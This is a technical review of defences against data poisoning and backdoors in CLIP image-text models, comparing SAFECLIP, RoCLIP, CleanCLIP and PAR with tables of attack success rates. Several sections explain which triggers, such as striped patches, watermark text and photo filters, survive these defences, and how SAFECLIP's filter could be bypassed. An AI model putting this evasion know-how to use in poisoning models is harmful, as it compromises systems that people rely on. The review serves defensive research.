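*Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (Xia, 2026) measured this loss on CLIP models without backdoors. It fine-tuned the image encoder of a ViT-B/32 model on one of four narrow tasks: satellite images, pet breeds, textures or traffic signs. It then tested zero-shot classification on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 everyday classes. The original model's accuracy was 61.33%. With the settings that worked best on each task, accuracy fell to about 25% after training on satellite images and about 4% after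 training on traffic signs. These results give a rough idea of how large the loss can be, though training on ImageNet's thousand varied classes may do less damage than training on traffic signs.

Some ways of fine-tuning preserve more of the model's zero-shot performance. Xia also used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them, and these models kept between 67% and 98% of their zero-shot score. Averaging the weights of the fine-tuned satellite model with those of the original raised the share it kept from 44% to 91%, and accuracy on satellite images was still 94.5%.

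These remedies carry a risk for backdoored models, though, which Xia could not have seen in clean ones. They preserve CLIP's abilities by keeping the weights close to the original ones, and a backdoored model's original weights contain the backdoor. Wei and colleagues tested points along the line between the weights of a backdoored classifier and those of its fine-tuned version, and for most triggers the backdoor remained intact along the whole line.

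## What does SAFECLIP do, and why is it prevention and not removal?

SAFECLIP trains a new CLIP model from scratch on data that may contain poisoned pairs, and aims to stop a backdoor from forming rather than repair an existing model. Papers often list it beside CleanCLIP because both defend against the same attacks, but CleanCLIP needs the finished model and a supply of clean pairs. SAFECLIP needs no clean data, but it does need the whole suspect training set, so someone who has downloaded a backdoored model without that data cannot use SAFECLIP.

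Hossain, Sajeeda and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, also separate defences that act during pre-training, the original training run on the full dataset, from defences that fine-tune a finished model. Their example of a pre-training defence is RoCLIP, a 2023 method that keeps every image and gives it a different caption from time to time. They incorrectly describe it as removing poisoned pairs from the dataset.

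### How SAFECLIP keeps poisoned pairs apart

The contrastive loss learns poisoned pairs quickly. Yang and colleagues, who introduced SAFECLIP in 2024, trained an ordinary CLIP model on data with 0.01% poison. After one epoch (one pass over the data), the poisoned pairs had about the same image-caption similarities as the clean ones, which makes them hard to filter out by similarity. The same three researchers, Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, had tested such filtering in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023). They trained CLIP for one epoch on a million pairs and looked for a similarity cut-off that would discard 75% of the poisoned pairs. At 0.01% poison, this cut-off also discarded 44.3% of the clean pairs, and at 0.1% it discarded 98.3%. A real defender would do worse, because the researchers set the cut-off knowing which pairs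 were poisoned.

SAFECLIP therefore holds back the contrastive loss until it has sorted the data:

1. For five epochs, it trains each encoder separately with a self-supervised loss.
2. It makes one pass over all the pairs with the contrastive loss, at a learning rate of 5e-6, a hundredth of the main rate.
3. It computes the similarity of each image to its caption and fits two overlapping bell curves (a Gaussian mixture) to the results. A pair enters the "safe" set if it belongs to the curve with the higher mean with a probability above 0.9. All other pairs are "risky".
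4. It trains with the contrastive loss on augmented copies of the safe pairs. The images and captions of the risky pairs get only the self-supervised loss.
5. After each epoch, it ranks the pairs again and enlarges the safe set by 1% of the dataset.

Suppose a poisoned pair consists of a photograph of a cat and a caption about a plane. The self-supervised loss moves the photograph towards other photographs of cats and the caption towards other captions about planes, without ever comparing the two, so the pair starts out badly matched.

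Backdoors complicate this, because the poisoned images also share a trigger and could cluster around it. SAFECLIP counters this by comparing each altered copy with a neighbour of the original, instead of with the original itself. Let z_i be the embedding of an image, z_i⁺ that of its altered copy, and NN(z_i) the most similar embedding in a pool of other images. For a batch of N images, the loss on the i-th is

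$$\mathcal{L}_i=-\log\frac{\exp(\langle \mathrm{NN}(z_i),z_i^{+}\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle \mathrm{NN}(z_i),z_k^{+}\rangle/\tau)}$$

SAFECLIP treats captions the same way. Poisoned images are rare, so the pool is almost entirely clean, and an image of a cat with the trigger will usually have an ordinary cat image as its neighbour.

After this stage, image and text embeddings still have little to do with each other, because the encoders have not trained together. The low-rate pass lines up the large clusters. Thousands of pairs about cats push the weights in the same direction, while the few poisoned pairs push elsewhere and have little effect at such a low rate. Yang and colleagues varied both stages, using targeted poisoning (which aims at particular test images, without a trigger) at 0.05% of the data:

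| Self-supervised epochs | Low-rate contrastive passes | Share of poisoned pairs that reach the safe set |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 12.28% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.09% |
| 5 | 2 | 6.8% |
| 1 | 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.03% |

Without the low-rate pass, the filter does little better than chance. It admits 12.28% of the poisoned pairs, while a random draw would admit 7 to 18%, the share of the data that safe sets usually start with. After one pass, it admits 0.09%, or less than one of the 500 poisoned pairs in a million at this poisoning rate. But after a second pass, it admits 6.8%, or 34 pairs. The method seems less sensitive to the learning rate than to the number of passes. When the rate for the single pass was ten times higher, targeted attacks still had a 0% success rate, although that test measured the finished model and not the filter.

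The results also depend on the threshold of 0.9, which put 10.3% of COCO, a set of 80,000 captioned photographs, and 7.2% of Visual Genome, a set of photographs with descriptions of their parts, into the safe set. At 0.95, these shares fell to 0.7% and 0%. At 0.5, they rose above 60%, but COCO's safe set then had about eight times the poisoning rate it had at 0.9. The researchers could see this trade-off because they knew which pairs they had poisoned, but a defender doesn't know this and has to trust that 0.9 suits a new dataset as well as it suited these.

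The main training run also needs protection because the safe set keeps growing. On CC3M, it starts at 17.8% of the pairs and grows by one percentage point per epoch, to a little over 60% after 48 epochs. The self-supervised loss on the risky pairs keeps the images and captions of poisoned pairs badly matched, so these pairs stay near the bottom of the ranking. When Yang and colleagues removed this loss, targeted attacks succeeded on 12.5% of the chosen images, or two out of 16. When they kept the loss but removed the nearest neighbours, the success rate was 12.5 to 25%.

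### The 2024 results and the comparison with RoCLIP

Yang and colleagues poisoned 0.05% of the data for targeted poisoning and BadNet, and 0.15% for the other triggers. Each cell gives the attack success rate as a percentage for ordinary CLIP training, RoCLIP and SAFECLIP.

| Attack | CC3M | COCO | Visual Genome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted poisoning | 93.75 / 0 / 0 | 62.5 / 0 / 0 | 62.5 / 37.5 / 0 |
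| BadNet | 100 / 0 / 0 | 31.0 / 0 / 0 | 1.3 / 0 / 0 |
| Label-consistent | 58.3 / 0 / 0 | 71.6 / 0 / 0 | 28.6 / 0 / 0 |
| Blended | 100 / 0 / 0.3 | 95.3 / 2.6 / 2 | 90.3 / 9.6 / 5 |
| WaNet | 96 / 0 / 0 | 7.6 / 0 / 0 | 18.6 / 0 / 0 |

Some of the zeros are weak evidence for the defence, because BadNet hardly worked on Visual Genome even without a defence, and neither did WaNet on COCO. The CC3M column is the most convincing, because every attack was strong there without a defence.

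RoCLIP blocks most of the same attacks with a simpler method. In every second or third epoch, it pairs each image with the most similar caption in a pool of random captions instead of the image's own caption. It will probably pair a clean photograph of a dog with another caption about dogs. It is unlikely to pair a poisoned image with a caption about the target label, because early in training the model has not yet linked the two. In the remaining epochs, RoCLIP uses the original pairs, with augmentation.

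With training on CC3M, both defenses reduced zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, from 19.4% for ordinary CLIP to 18.2% for SAFECLIP and 5.8% for RoCLIP. Averaged over ten datasets, RoCLIP lost 9.7 points compared with ordinary CLIP and SAFECLIP gained 0.9. The comparison is somewhat unfair to RoCLIP, which trained for 24 epochs because longer training makes attacks on it more successful, while the others trained for 48. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* later trained RoCLIP on CC3M too, and it usually lost about four points on ImageNet.

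Part of SAFECLIP's success against patch triggers may come from data augmentation rather than its filter. In a RoCLIP ablation on 100,000 pairs, the attack success rate of a patch backdoor was 42.3% with ordinary training, 0.67% with the caption pool alone and 0.33% with augmentation alone. The patch always sat in the top left corner, where a random crop can easily cut it off. SAFECLIP applies the same kinds of augmentation to its safe pairs, but its ablations measured targeted poisoning, so they don't show how much augmentation helps against patches.

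### Why CleanCLIP's loss fails on poisoned data

CleanCLIP's loss also has a contrastive and a self-supervised part, but Bansal and colleagues found that using it from the start on poisoned data does not stop most backdoors from forming. In 2023, Yang and colleagues tried it on 100,000 pairs, 150 of which had a trigger. The backdoor succeeded on 49% of images, the same as with ordinary training, while RoCLIP reduced the success rate to 0%. CleanCLIP's loss did help against targeted poisoning, reducing its success rate from 75% to 25%.

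The SAFECLIP paper cites this earlier work as evidence that CleanCLIP's loss *increases* attack success on poisoned data, but the comparison shows no increase. The mechanism that Yang and colleagues propose is still a plausible explanation for why the loss fails to help. The self-supervised part can gather the triggered images into one cluster and their captions into another, and the contrastive part then joins the two clusters. SAFECLIP uses the same two parts but does not apply the contrastive part to any pair it flags as possibly poisoned. CleanCLIP applies it to every pair, which is harmless only if all the pairs are clean.

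### Cost, poisoning rates and adaptive attacks

Yang and colleagues report that SAFECLIP adds 29.84% to training time. The warm-up takes six ordinary epochs, fitting the bell curves takes 0.35 of an epoch, and each update of the safe set takes 0.1. Their total matches a run of 32 epochs, since (6.35 + 3.2) / 32 = 29.84%. For the 48 epochs of the main experiments, the same calculation gives about 23%. RoCLIP adds about 6%.

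Heavier poisoning is a known weak point, though the paper's evidence conflicts. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, one targeted attack in 16 succeeded on a million-pair subset of CC3M. At 0.5%, BadNet had a success rate of 0% on COCO, yet the paper also lists as a limitation that the warm-up could not separate most of the poisoned pairs at that rate. Both can be true if something other than the filter, such as augmentation, stopped the attack. Yang and colleagues suggest that a small set of clean pairs would let SAFECLIP handle higher rates, but they did not test this.

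The paper also considers attackers who know about the defence. One such attack targets the self-supervised stage by putting the trigger on images of the target class and leaving their captions correct. The filter sent 94.5% of these images to the risky set, and the attack success rate was 0% for a classifier trained on top of the image encoder. But 5.5% of the images reached the safe set, about 60 times the share in the ablation above. The paper argues that SAFECLIP would catch a second attack, which blends two images, but doesn't test this. Attacks with several triggers at once failed on COCO. None of these tests involved an attacker who chose poisoned pairs for their high image-caption similarity, which is the obvious way to get past the filter.

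### Later tests by other groups

Other researchers have found SAFECLIP much less reliable. They were all presenting a rival defence or a new attack, so they had little reason to tune SAFECLIP well, but their results point to the same weakness.

The most detailed test of SAFECLIP is in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, which used CC3M and SAFECLIP's recommended settings. The paper also proposes its own prevention method, which trains an ordinary model on the suspect data, deletes the 10% of pairs whose images lie in unusually sparse regions of the embedding space, and trains a second model from scratch on the rest. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

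| Attack | No defence | RoCLIP | SAFECLIP | Delete and retrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Label-consistent | 95.0 | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.0 |
| WaNet | 83.8 | 13.4 | 9.4 | 0.5 |
| Blended (a faint cartoon) | 75.9 | 51.4 | 53.6 | 0.6 |
| Photo filter | 78.7 | 14.6 | 54.5 | 9.6 |
| Targeted poisoning | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

SAFECLIP again did not reduce accuracy, which was about 17% on ImageNet. It stopped the patch attack, but the cartoon overlay and the photo filter still worked on more than half the images. A high poisoning rate can't explain these failures, since no attack used a rate above 0.1%.

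The filter is the more likely cause. The paper also reports how often SAFECLIP's filter ranked a random poisoned pair as more suspicious than a random clean one, where chance is 50%. The rate was 83% for the patch and 86% for WaNet, but 57% for the cartoon overlay, 47% for the label-consistent trigger and 46% for the photo filter. The label-consistent result is expected, because a correct caption leaves no mismatch to detect. Targeted poisoning still succeeded even though the filter's rate was 82%. However, that test had a single target image, and a handful of poisoned pairs can be enough for such an attack.

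*Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found a similar split between triggers. On COCO, SAFECLIP held BadNet to 0.33% but left Blended at 36.67% and targeted poisoning at 25%. On a million pairs from CC3M, Blended was at 5.47% and targeted poisoning at 6.25%. The paper gives inconsistent poisoning rates, from 0.05% to 5%, so it is unclear how severe the test was. Its criticism that SAFECLIP treats over 70% of clean data as risky at a 0.5% poisoning rate is weaker than it seems, because SAFECLIP starts with more than 80% of the data in the risky set even at a 0.05% rate.

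Poisoned captions are even harder for SAFECLIP to defend against. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) studied attacks in which the poisoned captions describe a different class from the one in the image. It selected and rewrote captions so that even the background details fit the class described. In its backdoor tests, the trigger was a word or sentence in a search query, and an attack counted as a success if an image of the target class came first in the results. The tests used a million pairs from CC3M, with ten epochs of training.

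| Success rate (%) | No defence | RoCLIP | CleanCLIP | SAFECLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted poisoning | 95.83 | 70.83 | 75.00 | 64.17 |
| Trigger word | 92.66 | 48.21 | 90.66 | 29.72 |
| Trigger sentence | 98.68 | 91.15 | 86.63 | 60.96 |

SAFECLIP did best in every row, including against CleanCLIP with 100,000 clean pairs, but it still left a trigger sentence working three times in five, which is not an adequate defence. Ten epochs is also a short run for SAFECLIP, which uses the first six for warm-up.

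*BadCLIP++* (Liang, Jing and colleagues, 2026), which introduces an attack designed to persist, concludes instead that SAFECLIP removes backdoors but lowers accuracy too much to be practical. The tests used OpenAI's ResNet-50 model and 500,000 pairs, 0.3% of them poisoned. SAFECLIP held the success rate of all 13 attacks in the comparison to 0.37% or less, but ImageNet accuracy fell from about 59% to between 15% and 19%. RoCLIP kept accuracy near 58%, but BadNet still succeeded 91.06% of the time and the new attack 97.05%.

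Their settings suggest another interpretation of the result. They ran SAFECLIP for ten epochs at a learning rate of 1e-6, instead of 48 epochs at 5e-4. RoCLIP's 58% is also far more than training from scratch on half a million pairs could produce, so that run must have started from OpenAI's weights, and the SAFECLIP run presumably did too. If so, the self-supervised warm-up misaligned two encoders that were already aligned, and a few epochs at a low learning rate on a small safe set could not realign them. The result is then good evidence that SAFECLIP is a poor way to repair a trained model, but little evidence about training with SAFECLIP from scratch, where neither Yang and colleagues nor the later test on CC3M found a serious loss of accuracy.

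### When retraining is possible

Retraining suits a developer who still has the training data and enough compute for another run. A run on CC3M takes about 100 GPU-hours, and SAFECLIP adds roughly a quarter to that. Deleting suspicious pairs and retraining takes two full runs if the first model does not already exist, but it protected the model better than SAFECLIP in the one test that compared them. The choice is easiest for a developer who has not trained the model yet, because prevention adds little compute relative to the run.

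Most people who use CLIP don't have the original training data. OpenAI did not release the 400 million pairs behind its models, so nobody outside the company can run SAFECLIP on that data. Public datasets are only partly available, because many of their links no longer work. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* reports that only 2.3 million of CC3M's roughly three million pairs could be downloaded. Anyone who retrains on the remaining pairs is using different data than the original developer did, and it may include new poison from lapsed domains.

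The other obstacle is scale. If compute grows in proportion to the data, training with SAFECLIP on 400 million pairs would take about 17,000 GPU-hours, even with a small image encoder, and no one has shown that its filter works on a dataset that large. Retraining on CC3M instead yields a model with 17 to 19% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with nearly 60% for the model it would replace. Fine-tuning avoids both obstacles. CleanCLIP's standard recipe processes a million pairs, counting repeats, compared with 144 million for SAFECLIP on CC3M, and it needs only the weights from the original developer.

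## Does removal depend on how the model was pre-trained?

A backdoor can be much harder to remove from some models than others, depending on how they were pre-trained. Verma et al. compared models that had learned the same backdoor under different training objectives. When ResNet-50 models were trained with the contrastive loss alone, fine-tuning with CleanCLIP removed the backdoor without reducing their accuracy. Models trained with an added self-supervised loss lost up to 45% of their accuracy before the backdoor was gone. The paper first circulated in 2023 as *Effective Backdoor Mitigation Depends on the Pre-training Objective* and appeared in a journal in 2025.

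The added loss has the same form as the one CleanCLIP uses to remove backdoors. Developers have good reason to train with it because it tends to raise zero-shot accuracy. Several models include it, among them SLIP, a 2022 successor to CLIP.

### Two objectives, one repair

Verma et al. trained models from scratch on CC3M and on CC6M, which is six million pairs from a larger collection of web captions. They added the BadNet patch to 0.05% of the pairs (1,500 in CC3M and 3,000 in CC6M). They trained two models on each dataset, one with the contrastive loss only and one with the contrastive and self-supervised losses combined. These were the only two objectives they tested, although the abstract refers to "various pre-training objectives".

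The combined loss would normally have produced the more accurate model, making the two harder to compare. The researchers therefore used the combined-loss checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) whose accuracy was closest to that of the best contrastive-only model. On CC6M, the two models started with accuracies of 23.86% and 23.76%. All four models had an attack success rate above 99%.

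The researchers fine-tuned each model on 100,000 clean pairs for 20 epochs. They tried 12 to 23 learning rates per model and tested the result after every epoch. On CC6M, this gave 240 candidate repairs for the contrastive-only model and 460 for the combined-loss model. They counted a repair as successful if the attack success rate was 5% or less, and reported the most accurate candidate that met this limit. The search was more thorough for the combined-loss model, so its poor result is unlikely to be due to careless tuning.

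On CC6M, the contrastive-only model had 24.04% accuracy after the repair, slightly higher than before, while the combined-loss model's accuracy fell to 13.05%. On CC3M, accuracy rose from 16.00% to 16.49% for the contrastive-only model and fell from 17.04% to 14.16% for the combined-loss model. Verma et al. call CleanCLIP ineffective on the combined-loss models because removing the backdoor lowers accuracy too much, although some settings do remove it.

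They then varied the encoder, the trigger and how the backdoor got into the model. The table gives the change in clean accuracy, as a share of the starting accuracy, for repairs that reached the 5% limit.

| Backdoored model | Contrastive loss only | Combined losses |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 on CC3M, BadNet | +3% | −17% |
| ResNet-50 on CC6M, BadNet | +1% | −45% |
| Label-consistent trigger, CC6M | +10% | −16% |
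| ViT image encoder, CC6M | −30% | −41% |
| Finished CLIP model, poisoned by fine-tuning | −17% | −33% |

The combined-loss model did worse in every row, but the contrastive-only model still lost 30% of its accuracy when its image encoder was a ViT (vision transformer). Training with the contrastive loss alone therefore does not guarantee that a backdoor can be removed without a large drop in accuracy. The finished CLIP model, which started at about 60% accuracy, lost 17%, close to the loss CleanCLIP caused in OpenAI's ViT-B/32 in tests by Abdelraheem and colleagues.

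The label-consistent trigger failed when Bansal and colleagues trained on poisoned data with both losses, but it succeeded on 88% of images in the CC6M model, which was trained with twice as many poisoned pairs as theirs.

### Has the self-supervised loss already done its work?

One possible reason is that CleanCLIP has nothing new to teach a combined-loss model. Suppose pre-training ends at weights θ* where the training loss is nearly flat. Poisoned pairs make up only 0.05% of the data, so the loss on clean pairs is nearly flat there too. The first step of CleanCLIP follows the gradient

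$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}(\theta^*)+\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{SS}}(\theta^*)$$

In a contrastive-only model, the first term is close to zero but the second is large, because the model has never trained on the self-supervised loss. In a combined-loss model, the sum is close to zero. A higher learning rate would still change the weights, but mostly through random variation between batches, which can damage useful features as easily as the backdoor.

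Measurements on a model pre-trained only with the contrastive loss fit this account. Bansal, Singhi and colleagues report in conference slides that further training with the same loss lowered the average distance between a photograph and its triggered copy only from 1.62 to 1.58. CleanCLIP, which adds a loss not used in pre-training, lowered it to 0.57.

Verma et al. tested whether the overlap between the training and repair losses explains why the backdoor survives in the combined-loss model. They added a third loss to the repair that had not been used in pre-training. They sorted the clean images into 1,000 groups and trained the image encoder, through a linear classifier, to predict each image's group. In one version, the groups came from clustering the encoder's own embeddings. In the other, a much stronger model, SigLIP ViT-L/14, assigned each image to an ImageNet class. A real defender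 might not have such labels, but they show how well the approach could work at best. Neither version removed the backdoor while preserving accuracy. Verma et al. concluded that the overlap was not the whole reason, and that the combined loss plants the backdoor more strongly.

The experiment shows that adding an unfamiliar loss isn't enough, but the overlap could still be harmful, because the new loss might be bad at removing backdoors. A better test, which the paper doesn't include, would be to pre-train a model with the contrastive and grouping losses and then apply ordinary CleanCLIP. If overlap is the problem, CleanCLIP should remove the backdoor, since its self-supervised loss would be new to that model. If any stronger pre-training objective makes the backdoor harder to remove, CleanCLIP should fail.

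Calling the backdoor "planted more strongly" also does little to explain the mechanism. The attack success rate before repair was slightly lower in the combined-loss models, so the only sign of a stronger backdoor is that it is harder to remove. One possible mechanism is the clustering of triggered images that Yang and colleagues proposed to explain why CleanCLIP's loss fails on poisoned data. Another is that, during pre-training, the self-supervised loss also matches each poisoned image with an altered copy of itself, which will often still show the trigger. The encoder would then learn to respond to the trigger even after rotations and colour changes, the distortions that CleanCLIP relies on. The grouping experiment does not rule out this form of overlap.

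### What else could explain the difference

Accuracy does not explain the difference, because the researchers compared checkpoints with matched accuracy. The experiment on an already trained CLIP model gives even stronger evidence, since its two versions differed only in the objective used during poisoned fine-tuning. The combined-loss version had slightly lower accuracy (59.81% against 60.30%) and a weaker backdoor (90.24% against 99.20%), yet removing the backdoor reduced its accuracy about twice as much. The difficulty of removal may therefore depend on the loss used while the model learns the backdoor, rather than on all of its earlier training.

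The gap appeared on both datasets, so dataset size can't explain it either, though size may affect how wide the gap is. The combined-loss model lost 17% of its accuracy on CC3M and 45% on CC6M. But the number of poisoned pairs doubled along with the data, so these two results don't show how much of the difference is due to dataset size.

Batch size is harder to rule out as an explanation. The contrastive-only models were trained with a batch size of 256 and the combined-loss models with a batch size of 128. Over a full run of 64 epochs on CC6M, the contrastive-only models would receive about 1.5 million weight updates and the combined-loss models about 3 million. The extra updates alone might make a backdoor harder to remove, and the experiments did not control for this.

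### More effort on the harder model

Verma et al. also tried other ways to remove the backdoor from the combined-loss CC6M model. Raising the weight of the self-supervised loss to 2, 4, 6 or 8 brought no clear improvement, although the same change had helped Bansal et al. with contrastive-only models. A heavy penalty on large model weights failed at all nine strengths tested. So did "shrink and perturb", which multiplies every model weight by a number below one and adds random noise before fine-tuning.

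Training longer helped more than the paper's conclusion suggests. With up to 100 epochs instead of 20, the accuracy lost in reaching the 5% limit fell from 45% to about 24%, which would leave the model with about 18% accuracy. This is still a poor repair, but nobody knows whether even longer training would preserve more accuracy.

When the clean data was doubled to 200,000 pairs, the model lost about 90% of its accuracy, much more than with 100,000 pairs, but the extra data is unlikely to be the cause. The run with 200,000 pairs tried 14 learning rates and skipped most of those between 0.00003 and 0.001, a range that the search with 100,000 pairs had covered closely, so it may have missed the best one. If so, the size of the reported loss depends heavily on how finely one searches, and a defender has less to guide the search than the researchers had.

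### When to stop

Verma et al. could pick the best of several hundred candidates because they knew the trigger. A defender doesn't know it and can use only clean accuracy to decide when to stop.

For the contrastive-only CC6M model, it hardly mattered when fine-tuning stopped. In three runs with different learning rates, accuracy and attack success rate moved smoothly towards good values and stayed there, so a defender could train for as long as the budget allowed and keep the last model. For the model pre-trained with the combined losses, the best candidate in each of three runs appeared partway through. Further training could lower the accuracy and raise the attack success rate again, even though the clean pairs contained no trigger. A defender would therefore have trouble finding the model with 13.05% accuracy reported in the main result. Keeping the last model, or the one with the highest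 clean accuracy, could easily leave them with a working backdoor.

### When the clean data isn't quite clean

Verma et al. tested the effect of a little poison in the fine-tuning data by including 5 or 10 poisoned pairs among the 100,000. A random sample of 100,000 pairs from the poisoned training data would contain about 50, so about five would remain if screening caught nine out of ten.

Those five pairs made the backdoor much harder to remove. The best contrastive-only models kept their accuracy, but the attack still succeeded 30 to 50% of the time. On CC6M, the combined-loss model had to lose about 80% of its accuracy to reach the 5% limit. On CC3M, every attempted repair of the combined-loss model left the attack success rate at 90% or higher.

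The likely reason is that the poisoned pairs train the model directly on the trigger, while the clean pairs counteract it only indirectly. Over 20 epochs, the model sees each poisoned pair 20 times. The poisoned pairs had the same trigger and target label as the original poison, so the model only had to retain an association it already had. A defender who draws "clean" pairs from the suspect dataset would be in this situation. A different attacker's poison in a separate dataset would have to plant a new backdoor, which is probably harder with five pairs.

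A defender can reduce the risk by screening the pairs more strictly. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* reports that general-purpose outlier detectors find poisoned CLIP pairs with high accuracy, whereas detectors built for ordinary classifiers sometimes fail. But the screening has to be nearly perfect, because five missed pairs can be enough to make CleanCLIP fail.

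Another option is to replace web data with captioned pictures from an image generator, which Singh and colleagues tried with their own removal method, PAR (Perturb and Recover). In two tests on OpenAI's ViT-B/32, 250,000 synthetic image-caption pairs removed more of the backdoor than the same number of real ones, but left ImageNet accuracy 4 to 7 points lower. They also report that PAR still works when a small amount of backdoored data remains among the real pairs.

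### The advice and its price

Verma et al. advise developers who train on web data to use the contrastive loss alone, so that fine-tuning on clean data is more likely to remove a backdoor later. They acknowledge that this may slightly reduce accuracy. Their main comparison can't measure the reduction because they deliberately chose checkpoints of equal accuracy.

The developer accepts this drawback whether or not anyone has poisoned the data, and the protection is uncertain, particularly for a ViT. The advice can't help someone who has downloaded a finished model, although knowing the training objective would help that person judge how far to trust a repair. The advice is also somewhat at odds with SAFECLIP, which uses self-supervised losses to keep backdoors out. If a poisoned pair gets past SAFECLIP's filter, the resulting backdoor might be harder for CleanCLIP to remove, but nobody seems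 to have tested the two methods in sequence.

No one seems to have repeated the comparison on larger models either. Singh and colleagues extended their tests to ViT-L/14 and to SigLIP, which learns to match images and captions with a different loss from CLIP's. But they poisoned pre-trained models by fine-tuning them, and did not compare backdoors learned with and without a self-supervised loss. The result therefore rests on one team's models, and the only ones that team trained from scratch had at most about 24% accuracy on ImageNet.

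## Does CleanCLIP remove only triggers that resemble its augmentations?

How well CleanCLIP works depends on the trigger as well as on the pre-training. In 2023, Bansal and colleagues wrote that their method makes no assumptions about the type of backdoor attack. CleanCLIP can be used without knowing what the trigger looks like, but none of the triggers they tested had a regular pattern, such as stripes or letters. When Singh and colleagues tried such structured triggers, the triggers often still worked on at least half the test images after CleanCLIP. They suspect that CleanCLIP removes only triggers that resemble the distortions it applies to images during fine-tuning. Their experiments support this explanation less strongly than the finding that structured triggers often survive.

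### Stripes, triangles and text instead of noise

Singh and colleagues kept the two standard ways of adding a trigger, a small patch and a faint overlay, but replaced the random noise with more regular patterns. The patch became thin coloured stripes, and the overlay became stripes, low-contrast triangles or the word "Watermarked" in red. Watermarks are common on web images, so a watermark trigger would not look suspicious in a training set.

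Each backdoor was planted in OpenAI's models by fine-tuning, and then CleanCLIP was run. Each cell gives the attack success rate (%) on ImageNet before and after CleanCLIP.

| Trigger | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise patch (BadNet) | 99.2 / 14.5 | 89.9 / 6.4 |
| Striped patch | 99.8 / 62.3 | 99.1 / 86.8 |
| Noise overlay (Blended) | 99.4 / 19.5 | 50.9 / 0.1 |
| Striped overlay | 95.6 / 61.8 | 99.8 / 15.2 |
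| Triangle overlay | 85.7 / 48.7 | 99.7 / 91.4 |
| Text overlay | 95.6 / 42.4 | 99.8 / 62.9 |

The two patches give the fairest comparison because they differ in little except their pattern. On ResNet-50, both backdoors worked on almost every image before the repair, but afterwards the striped one worked more than four times as often as the other. The gap was even wider on ViT-B/32.

The overlays are harder to compare because they also differ in strength. The noise made up 20% of each pixel's value, the stripes 3% and the triangles 15%, while the text made up 50% but only where the letters were. On ResNet-50, the stripes survived better than the noise despite being much fainter, so a stronger signal can't explain the difference. On ViT-B/32, the noise overlay worked on only half the images before CleanCLIP, so its near-total removal is weak evidence of how well CleanCLIP would remove a strong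 noise backdoor from that model.

The striped patch also survived CleanCLIP with other target labels. On ResNet-50, it still worked on 37.7% of images after cleaning when the target was "refrigerator" and on 72.9% when it was "strawberry". The trigger type and cleaning recipe were the same, so the rate for one label is only a rough guide to the rate for others. Even at a tenth of the usual poisoning rate, the striped patch worked on 92% of images before cleaning.

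### Is resemblance to the augmentations the reason?

CleanCLIP's self-supervised loss trains the image encoder to ignore whatever the augmentations change. If the augmentations include random noise, the encoder learns to ignore noise, and a noise trigger stops working. The augmentations don't include stripes, so a striped trigger still works.

Singh and colleagues tested this by adding stripes to CleanCLIP's augmentations. On ResNet-50, this change lowered the striped overlay's success rate after CleanCLIP from 61.8% to 0.1%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 53%. The text overlay's success rate fell only from 42.4% to 34.6%.

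The experiment shows that a close enough resemblance is *sufficient* to remove a backdoor. This is not surprising, because the self-supervised loss was now computed on striped images and pulled them directly back towards their originals. As Singh and colleagues point out, anyone who knows the trigger can add an augmentation that resembles it. The experiment doesn't show that resemblance is the reason ordinary CleanCLIP removes noise triggers.

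CleanCLIP's image distortions don't seem to include noise, although Singh and colleagues write that they "most likely" do. CleanCLIP takes its distortions from AutoAugment, and *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) lists the operations that AutoAugment can combine. They shift, shear and rotate the image, invert it, and change its colours, contrast, brightness and sharpness, but none of them adds random noise.

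Two operations on the list resemble triggers more closely than the others do. Cutout turns a random square grey, and Sample Pairing lays another image over the first, with a weight of up to 0.4 according to *AutoAugment* (2018). But a second photograph resembles triangles or letters more than pixel noise, so Sample Pairing should help at least as much against the structured overlays as against noise. Each AutoAugment policy also uses only some of the operations, and CleanCLIP may use neither of these two.

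Singh and colleagues also argue that structured triggers survive because they are still present after the distortions. That could matter if CleanCLIP trained on poisoned data, but it fine-tunes on clean pairs, which contain no triggers to distort.

Several other results fit the explanation poorly:

- CleanCLIP left the striped overlay working on 61.8% of images with ResNet-50 but on only 15.2% with ViT-B/32, although the distortions were the same.
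- RoCLIP uses the same distortions, but when Singh and colleagues adapted it to fine-tuning, it left the noise patch at 75.1%, not far below the striped patch at 82.0%.
- In *InverTune*'s tests on ResNet-50, CleanCLIP left the Blended overlay at 52.36% and SIG, an overlay of regular waves, at 36.72%. The regular pattern was the easier one to remove.
- The higher learning rate that weakened the striped patch did so without any stripes in the distortions.

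The best evidence on the other side is that weighting the self-supervised loss more heavily helped against noise triggers in Bansal and colleagues' small models but not against the striped patch in other models. The comparison is imperfect because the models differed, but the loss seems to affect noise in a way that it doesn't affect stripes.

Another possible reason is that photographs contain many edges, stripes and letters but little pixel noise. Fine-tuning on photographs has to preserve the features that respond to edges and letters, whereas features that respond only to noise can change without raising the loss. If so, any training on photographs would remove noise triggers unusually easily, whatever distortions it used. Running CleanCLIP against noise triggers, with and without noise among its distortions, could separate the two explanations, but no one seems to have done this.

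Whatever the cause, success against random-noise triggers doesn't show that CleanCLIP will remove other triggers. Most of the evidence for CleanCLIP came from tests with random-noise triggers, so it made the method look more effective than it is.

### How PAR works

Singh and colleagues' own method, PAR, does not use the self-supervised loss. It trains both encoders until their embeddings are very different from the backdoored model's, and uses the contrastive loss on clean pairs to restore the match between images and captions. Singh and colleagues reason that a large enough change will destroy the backdoor whatever its trigger looks like.

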